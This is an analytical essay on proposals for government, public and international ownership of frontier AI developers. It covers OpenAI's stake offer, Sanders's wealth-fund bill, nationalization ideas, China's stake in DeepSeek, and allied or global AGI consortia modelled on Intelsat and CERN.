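In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund, which the state would hold and whose returns it would use or distribute. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and no other company had agreed to join.

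Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each US resident. By November they valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which raises the value of the stake to about $183 per resident. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each resident would get about $9 a year.

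Alaska's fund is on a different scale. It holds more than $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so the fund has around $120,000 for each of them. Its income also comes from oil that people are already buying. OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A company with such losses is unlikely to pay dividends, so a fund holding its shares would have to sell some to pay anyone.

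OpenAI presents the offer as a way to share AI's gains with the public, a reason that doesn't depend on rivalry with China. Investors who spoke to the news site Axios for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* call the idea a PR stunt and a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The news came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, so the idea can't have started as a response to that delay.

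### Trump and the Intel precedent

When Time asked Donald Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" and pointed to its stake in the chipmaker Intel. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the government invested $8.9 billion in Intel in August 2025 for about 9.9% of its shares. That stake gives the government little control over the company, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

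The US government gave Intel money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and took shares in return. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, it aimed to support domestic chipmaking, protect national security and earn taxpayers a return. Rivalry with China is a good argument for the subsidy but a weaker one for taking shares, since a grant would pay for the same factory. The shares let taxpayers gain if Intel recovers. By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen nearly 400%, although other chip stocks had also done well.

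OpenAI is a poor match for this precedent. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Rebecca Patterson points out that Intel was arguably a struggling company that needed support, while OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Her co-host, Sebastian Mallaby, is less sure about OpenAI's finances. There is also no pool of AI grants to convert into shares, so a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI would be giving the shares away, so the deal wouldn't pay for chips or improve the security of its model weights, and it is hard to see how it would help the United States stay ahead of China.

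Trump used China to argue against slowing down AI, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", but he didn't really use it to argue for public stakes. For those, he spoke of making the public partners in "this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, used the rivalry to argue against public ownership. He wrote that America wouldn't have won if it beat China and ended up with a "CCP-style social credit system". That is a reasonable worry if the government runs AI companies, but a strange one if it holds 5% of the shares and has no votes.

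Sacks might answer that passive stakes don't stay passive. Government stakes in companies have spread quickly, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July 2026 the Commerce Department wanted 51% of a battery start-up, Pure Lithium, partly so that the Pentagon could use its batteries. The company offered 9.9%, but Commerce was "fixed on 51%", according to a memo by the company's lawyers quoted in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. Pure Lithium refused. OpenAI could refuse too, though it needs the government's goodwill every time it releases a model.

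### Sanders's bill for half the shares

The bill that Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the public a controlling stake in companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to a public fund, leaving the existing owners with half of the company. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

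Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. Sanders's earlier op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" on the boards. The fund's representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals even when that hurt the company, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

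With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any measure that needed a majority, and it could pass one with the support of just one other shareholder. Its stake would also change the structures that now protect the developers' founders and missions. If the fund got half of every class of Anthropic's shares, for example, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would fall to about 25%.

The bill's commissioners must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Beating China is not among the bill's stated aims. The commissioners include a representative of labour and experts on AI safety and privacy, but none of them needs expertise in defence or foreign affairs. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. He also wants the public to be able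 to "slow it down". Someone who fears losing a race would count that against the bill.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% yearly payout could give each American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the cheques would use nearly all of that, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. The $7 trillion figure is probably too high, because it is based on share prices set by investors who expected managers to pursue profit. The more the commission restrains the companies, the less its shares are likely to be worth.

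The payout could also weaken the public's control. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold shares to cover its 5%, then after n years it would own

50% × 0.95ⁿ

of each company. It would lose its half of the votes in the first year and have about 24% after fourteen years. The public can keep the votes or have the cheques, at least until the companies make enough profit to pay for both.

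Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even if the new Democratic Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and the stake he praises does not interfere with management.

### A public developer beside the private ones

One proposal for public ownership starts from rivalry. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, accept that the United States needs to stay at the forefront of AI and is competing with China for economic and military power. They reject the conclusion that the country should therefore depend on a few dominant companies and leave them free of rules on market structure.

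They want the government to build its own data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the staff to do it. The government wouldn't need to own shares in private developers such as OpenAI, which would continue to operate but be regulated somewhat like public utilities. Congress might stop one company from owning chips, cloud computing and models at once, or make cloud providers serve every customer on equal terms.

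Sitaraman and Pascal's security argument is largely that a government relying on one supplier can lose a service because the owner dislikes its policy. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the satellite network Starlink during the war in Ukraine. Officials who build models themselves could also better judge what companies are selling. If a model developed a catastrophic ability, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather that accountable public employees encountered it first.

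Lockwood (2024), who has worked in the AI infrastructure business, thinks in *A critique of the call for public AI* that advocates of public AI badly underestimate the difficulty. They hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", and he replies that there is no such thing in AI. He also doubts the comparison with utilities, because a power company has to stay near its customers but AI developers face competitors abroad who can move faster. He points out that the Department of Energy already runs advanced supercomputers by relying on contractors.

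Lockwood could not imagine a successful company withholding an important product from the government over politics. Less than two years later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for some purposes. Sitaraman and Pascal can fairly cite this as an example of the dependence they feared. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so competition between companies may be enough to solve the problem.

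The proposal is most convincing if the public developer doesn't have to lead. A model somewhat behind the best would cost a fraction as much, and the government could still use it to run sensitive services and train officials to test private models. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, the public developer would have to match OpenAI's spending and salaries, which makes Lockwood's objections hard to answer.

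### Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) would go further and nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the companies failed. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and face free competitors from China, so the companies might be useful to the public but worthless to shareholders.

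In that case, they would split each company in two. National laboratories would take over the research under congressional supervision, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with it could leave. The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and try to make AI as useful as possible. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs, though none of their models competes with the best American ones.

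Investors have not rejected the companies so far. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November, and OpenAI's valuation has risen by almost half since March, although OpenAI had to cut its fundraising target and delay its stock-market listing. If models are as interchangeable as Schneier and Sanders say, a public utility could also achieve much of what they want at lower cost by running a free model instead of taking over a company. But it wouldn't get the staff who keep improving the models that way, and civil-service pay would drive many of them away.

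This argument for public ownership rests on the public good. In it, China is the source of cheap models that might bankrupt OpenAI, not a danger that public ownership would reduce. Someone who feared a Chinese lead would be unlikely to accept laboratories that had stopped trying to build AGI.

Spencer Ackerman wants nationalization without waiting for a collapse. Many readers took his October column as a call for a bailout, so he explained in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing. He regards nationalization as a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to achieve it.

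The law is a serious obstacle to public ownership. The Defense Production Act lets officials put their orders first, but that power falls far short of ownership. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and at November's valuations, a fair price for OpenAI and Anthropic would be more than $3 trillion. Sanders tries to avoid paying compensation by calling his transfer a tax, but the owners would surely challenge that in court.

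Ackerman's fear of AI in the hands of a few rich men would be a reason to act even if no other country could build it. But he also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Confiscation would give that state's officials full control, so he needs to explain who would restrain them.

Left-wing politicians are preparing for an AI crash in a different way. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters led the drafting of a resolution that would refuse public money to failing AI companies and help the people hurt by the crash. The resolution could be combined with Schneier and Sanders's plan, as long as investors lost their money before the state stepped in.

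| Plan | Public share | Votes | Board rights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 9.9% | Mostly follow the board's advice | None | Domestic chipmaking and a return for taxpayers |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Not settled | None reported | Sharing wealth |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half | Equal representation | Democratic control and sharing wealth |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | All of a new public developer | None in private companies | None in private companies | Rivalry, and independence from contractors |
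| Schneier and Sanders | 100%, if markets reject the companies | All | The state runs the laboratories | The public good |
| Ackerman | 100%, without payment | All | The state replaces the owners | Democratic control of a dangerous technology |

### The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, from a larger state fund for semiconductors. It invested in DeepSeek in June 2026, when the company raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made the other investors buy through a partnership he manages, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. Only the state fund bought shares directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder (2026).

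Liang still owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, so the fund can't outvote him. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, thinks the fund is meant to coordinate DeepSeek with the rest of China's AI industry. She compares the Chinese government to a company running a digital platform, because it attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. If DeepSeek designs its widely used models for Chinese chips, more developers will buy those chips and China will depend less on foreign suppliers. American politicians, by contrast, mostly talk about sharing AI's profits with citizens.

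Beijing's decision to undo Meta's purchase of Manus fits Zhang's description of a platform that is hard to leave. Her evidence about DeepSeek is weaker. She mentions that DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's chips. The state fund's investment may sustain that change, but it didn't cause it. DeepSeek released V4 in April, two months before the fund invested, and American export controls had already given it a strong reason to adapt.

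The Intel stake resembles the Chinese fund more than OpenAI's offer does, because it supports a domestic supplier for national security reasons. If the United States wanted to use shareholdings to compete with China, it would probably do better to buy stakes in chip and power companies that needed capital than to accept a gift from OpenAI.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer gains when the developer releases a profitable model, and the same government may have to decide whether that model is safe. Suppose that a release would raise the company's value by V and the government owns a fraction s. Its stake gives it a reason worth

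sV

to approve. If V is $100 billion, that is $5 billion for a 5% stake and $50 billion for Sanders's 50%.

A public stake in an AI company could make officials reluctant to block a model's release, because the share price can fall the same day. The government already takes 21% of profits through federal corporate tax, and a 5% stake adds little to that, but the tax on a new model arrives years later, if at all. The effect would be greater if the shares went into household accounts, as OpenAI has suggested, because a president who stopped a dangerous model would then be cutting balances that millions of voters could check on their phones.

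Separating the owner from the regulator would help. Sanders's commissioners would have public safety among their duties and couldn't lift an export control themselves, but they would answer to the same Congress and president as the officials who could. Trump raised another difficulty when he told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. Officials who test models before release would know much that ordinary shareholders don't, so a public fund would need strict rules about when it could trade.

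The government might also favour the companies it owns over those it doesn't. Altman's plan would reduce this problem by giving the government the same share of every leading developer, but a new competitor would still face a regulator that owns shares in all the established firms. American Action Forum adds that government representatives on every board could lead rival companies to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes that way, though the ban would be hard to enforce when all the representatives have the same instructions.

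Zhang's other worry is that public ownership would make the developers too big to fail. The government would pay nothing for a gift of shares, so the gift would not itself be a bailout, but officials who had promised voters a dividend from OpenAI would find it harder to let the company collapse. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but a later Congress could quickly change that rule if it were frightened enough.

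### Whether public owners would be slower

Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax companies that moved if they kept the same majority of owners or were still run from the United States. But it couldn't stop someone from founding the next developer in London. An American founder would also have a good reason to stop expanding a company whose sales were approaching $200 million.

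Raising money would also become more expensive. According to American Action Forum, the fund's share would stay at 50% when a company issued new shares, so the private owners would bear all the dilution. If a company issued new investors a 10% stake, the existing private owners' share would fall from 50% to 40%, compared with 45% without the rule. This would soon affect developers that need tens of billions of dollars a year.

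Sanders can count some delay as a benefit because his case doesn't depend on beating anyone. Supporters of a passive stake can answer concerns about delay by saying that it leaves the managers and their incentives almost unchanged. Sitaraman and Pascal can't give either reply for their public developer. They argue that competition from it would make the private companies more innovative, which might be true, but it would take years to find out.

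An older American case gives little reason to expect public projects to move quickly. In the First World War, Woodrow Wilson began a dam and nitrate works at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, because the United States feared losing the imported nitrates it needed for explosives and lacked Germany's best process for replacing them. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts how Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for the site and created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public company that brought cheap electricity to the region. The project eventually succeeded, but the dam wasn't finished until years after the war ended.

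### Whether shares without votes achieve anything

A passive stake looks useless to a government that wants control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so even 5% of the ordinary votes wouldn't get the government a board seat. The simplest explanation is that a passive stake is meant to make money, and that officials have other ways to get a model withdrawn, as when they took Fable 5 offline without the government owning any of Anthropic.

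Governments may not need shareholder votes to influence who runs a company. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, reportedly under heavy lobbying from the White House, although the government owned no Nvidia shares. Trump said keeping Huang was imperative for America's lead over China.

For people who want legal control instead of presidential lobbying, Kim mentions proposals for non-voting shares and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. If a developer issued both, citizens would share in the profits and officials could stop a dangerous release without being able to choose the company's managers. Officials would be tempted to widen this veto too, so it would need a narrow definition of danger and a court to enforce that definition.

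## Joint projects among states

Several governments could run a frontier developer together, so that no single president controlled it. Some supporters want the United States and its allies to pool their money, chips and researchers to stay ahead of China. Others want China to join, so that countries don't have to race each other. Both groups talk of a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone.

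### An alliance to stay ahead

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for an alliance. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership among the US government, democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only governments and a few giant companies could afford. He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

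| Quality | What it means | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair and share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves can't get the system out | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys advanced AI before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful racing that leads to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
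| Not prone to misuse | The holder is unlikely to turn the AI against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the alliance first on five qualities and last on feasibility, and offers these judgements as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Feasibility deserves more weight than an equal share among the seven criteria, because an alliance has to form before it can provide safety or peace. If it has a 10% chance of forming, its other advantages are worth about a tenth as much, and the companies keep racing while diplomats negotiate.

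The partnership would build its computing cluster in the United States, where American security agencies would guard it. It would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot, and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Members could use the model over the internet, or licensed companies in each country could receive the weights. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. OpenAI and Google could still legally train frontier models outside the partnership, but they would struggle to get the chips.

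Belfield considers giving each state a veto, an equal vote or a vote that depends on its contribution. He expects Washington to make most decisions itself, because any of these rules could leave it deadlocked or outvoted. Allies could object or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the work while the United States gets the greatest military benefit. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

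The right to leave is a weak check once the cluster is running in the United States. The Netherlands would keep some influence, because each new cluster needs chips that only Dutch machines can make, but a country that had contributed only money would have very little. This weakens the case for ranking the alliance so far above a national project on misuse.

Belfield proposes two other institutions alongside the partnership. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether countries supervised frontier training properly. It would also monitor the partnership and the licensed companies that held the partnership's model weights. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that failed the agency's check couldn't import the best chips. Access to chips would give small countries a good reason to accept inspections,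 but China would have less reason, since the partnership might buy the entire newest generation of chips.

### One Western project or several

Belfield's alliance would eventually absorb competing Western developers, as a national project might. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines whether such a merger is a good idea.

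Merging the developers could lengthen or shorten the lead over China. Pooling chips should speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing approaches would slow it, and Beijing might merge its own labs or blockade Taiwan. For example, if pooling speeds up the Western project by six months, bureaucracy delays it by two, and China speeds up by five, the Western lead shrinks by a month.

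The effect on security is uncertain for similar reasons. Like a national project, a merged one would be easier to guard but a bigger target. If it grew larger than the separate companies put together, it would also have more employees and buildings to protect.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good models, so people outside the companies also gain from advances in AI. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself. Governments could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, but a later government could change that policy. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the developers would probably do more harm than good, but warns against confidence in either direction.

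An alliance answers this objection better than a national project only if the other members' votes can block actions Washington wants to take.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build one alone, but shared the project with other countries partly because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It wanted a propaganda victory, and a shared network would win more friends in the developing world than one it imposed. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

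In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set up a shared communications satellite system. Members invested capital, earned returns on it and paid for the service. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% as more countries joined. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, and the Europeans had about 31%.

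Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. The three non-European allies, Canada, Japan and Australia, together had only 8.5%, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and decisions about the satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months but couldn't block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

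The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT gave up management over the next six years. A government that expected AGI to bring a permanent advantage might be much less willing to give up control on schedule.

Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. The Soviet Union's competing system, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and remained small. Intersputnik's history is weak evidence about how China would respond to an AI alliance, because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic and the country had little need for an international network. Intelsat also never had to share the most sensitive technology, because its members' armed forces built separate satellites. With AGI, the same model might serve both commercial and military purposes.

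### Who would control an Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train large models outside the project without permission. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group might make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

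The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members, would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model or choosing its values would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

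The two-thirds vote is a weaker restraint than it looks. Before anyone bought the last 23%, the American share of the votes would be

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5%,

which is already more than two-thirds. The same would be true if companies bought all of the last 23%, because their shares carry no votes. The need to persuade five other founders is therefore the real restraint at the beginning. The draft treaty leaves that requirement out, apparently by mistake. Without it, the United States could decide everything alone until other countries had bought slightly more than 1% of the shares.

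The plan's physical safeguards may matter more than its votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a piece, so unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures should make it harder for an American president to seize the project. But if any one founder could use the switches, a hacker or a disgruntled leader could also stop the project.

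### A European laboratory

Many Europeans want a joint laboratory to avoid relying on either superpower. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that Europe must stop depending on AI from elsewhere, and calls for a single research centre to restore its technological sovereignty. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel add that catching up will cost more the longer the European Union waits.

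A Brussels think tank has developed much of the European plan. International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years. Centre for Future Generations' later *Building CERN for AI* would give member states final control of the laboratory through a board of representatives, while two expert boards would oversee its mission and the release of its work. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different levels, allowing the laboratory to work with them without sharing its most sensitive technology.

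The proposed budget is large for European science, but over three years it comes to little more than a tenth of what analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend in 2025 alone. A laboratory with that much money would probably trail OpenAI and Google, but it could give European hospitals and ministries a model that no foreign government could switch off. It would probably have to buy American-designed chips, though, and the US government could restrict their sale.

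A European laboratory could also strengthen Europe's position in negotiations over an American-led alliance. Belfield thinks Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers, and French and Scandinavian electricity could support a credible project without the United States. He doubts that the East Asian countries would risk joining, because they rely on American military protection. European governments might still get better terms by threatening to build their own laboratory than by asking for votes.

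### A monopoly that includes China

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most ambitious plan, which would make one international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every country could join, and the paper suggests that the United States and China could champion the project together. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific systems, perhaps for curing diseases, and share the results among its members. It would build more capable general systems only after proving that the existing ones were safe.

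The consortium would keep its weights at one isolated site, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore, instead of giving each member a copy. It would vet its scientists, have them work in separate compartments, and monitor their lives outside work. Many countries would join the ban on outside development, but far fewer people would have access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety but be harder to guard.

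To prevent cheating, member states would require cloud companies to block large training runs, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also keep a register of AI chips and refuse to sell chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that didn't join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times that. The ban would therefore have stopped the leading companies almost immediately, and the consortium would have to lower the limit as developers learned to train more capable models with less computing power.

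Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, which is the main difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare such monopolies with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. An AI monopoly would raise a similar problem, because American companies would have to give up a lead before anyone could be sure that China had stopped.

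Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if a monopoly doesn't, since no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI system. A laboratory limited to safety research wouldn't need to hold frontier model weights or ban anyone else's work, but it wouldn't end the race either. Other proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China limit dangerous training without building a laboratory together.

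### Speed and leaks

The European laboratory could probably start soonest, because it needs neither Washington's nor Beijing's agreement. Intelsat's founders went from an American law to signed interim agreements in only two years. They negotiated in a small group, left the hardest questions for later, and kept the talks out of the United Nations. But the Europeans in those talks had little bargaining power, because they couldn't build a competing system. Today the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making AI chips, so they could hold out for better terms. Belfield expects his four institutions to take years or decades, which is far too slow if AGI arrives by 2030. A monopoly would probably take longest, because it needs agreement between the main rivals and a way to verify it.

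Allies who contribute to a joint project can also leak its secrets. Belfield notes that the spy Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project as a British citizen. But he argues that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that guarding a single American cluster would limit the risk.

Forethought's divided weights would help a great deal against theft from storage. Suppose that a rival has an independent 30% chance of breaking into each of the nine founders' systems. If every founder held a full copy, the rival's chance of getting at least one would be

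1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%.

If it needed pieces from at least six founders, its chance would fall to about 2.5%. This protection ends when a data centre unlocks the weights to run the model, so every such site would still need excellent security.

In a consortium that included China, Chinese and American researchers would learn the project's methods legitimately and could take that knowledge home. Secrecy agreements would be hard to enforce against someone whose own government wanted those methods. A verified ban on large training runs would limit the damage, but the leaked methods would become dangerous if a member left the consortium.

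### The largest member and the excluded state

Every alliance in these plans gives the United States most of the power, since it probably wouldn't join otherwise. Allies can still make abuse harder if they hold pieces of the weights, house some of the data centres and supply the next generation of chips. In the worldwide monopoly, a neutral site such as Singapore would keep the laboratory out of any superpower's territory, but Singapore couldn't defend it against a superpower determined to seize it.

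Belfield thinks China would fear an alliance less than a national project. An American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack secretly with several allied governments and companies involved, and the partnership could show Beijing its safety test results. The argument about surprise is plausible. But to preserve its lead, the alliance would also keep China from buying the best chips, and test results wouldn't make that less threatening. Belfield himself says that a rival that expected to lose could accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or turn to sabotage and military threats. His high scores for peace assume that China would usually choose one of the first two.

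China could also build its own institutions. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes as an emerging institution. The organization is for cooperation on AI and its governance, so it is not yet a competing laboratory, but it gives countries outside an American alliance an alternative.

Forethought tries to give China a reason not to compete. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to models, trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% of shares set aside for them. Half of those shares would be split equally among countries and half by population, so China would receive a little under 1% of the project. It could buy more if it joined, but it would give up its own frontier programme for a minority stake in one that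 the United States mostly controlled. Beijing might accept if it was far behind or very afraid of losing control of AI, but if it thought it could catch up, it would see the offer as a request to concede.

The worldwide monopoly avoids this problem only if China joins. If China refused, the members' ban on selling it chips would make the consortium another alliance against China.

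## Whether there is a race, and whether a lead can be kept

Forethought's offer of a minority stake would appeal to Chinese leaders only if they thought they were far behind or feared losing control of AI. Most of the other arguments about who should build frontier AI also depend on what China wants and how close it is to achieving that.

### What China's government and companies want

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to build AGI. They want to use AI in factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices, and have written national plans for this since 2017. Robots are a particular priority, both in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. In June, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really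 in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". But he also testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI. Chan thinks it isn't the overriding goal for most of the industry, but one or two companies might be enough to build it. The American government had no AGI programme when OpenAI and Google built the leading models, so the lack of a Chinese government programme doesn't prove that China won't develop AGI.

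There is less evidence that the Chinese state is becoming interested in AGI, and most of it is indirect. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In June 2026 a state fund took voting shares in DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's founder had told investors he was committed to AGI. Chan describes China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". But China would need those chips whether it wanted a superintelligence or a million robots, so we can infer little from the chip programme about which it wants.

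Chan's fellow guest on the podcast, David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agrees that "race" is an oversimplification. He thinks American officials use the word mainly to justify policies after the fact. But he also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics than in American, so his view only partly supports the claim that the whole contest is an American invention.

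Better evidence would come from how Beijing uses its scarce chips. If officials took them from factories and hospitals and gave them to one developer for an enormous training run, Chan's account would look out of date. An order to stop publishing model weights would be almost as strong a sign, because a government that expected AGI to bring a permanent advantage would be unlikely to let companies give their best models away. Alibaba already offers some models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through paid online access, but the wish to make money is enough to explain that.

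### The Commission's evidence

When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its AGI programme in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the Commission's report offered no evidence for this. China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its target was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely points out that this is only slightly more than market analysts were predicting for China anyway.

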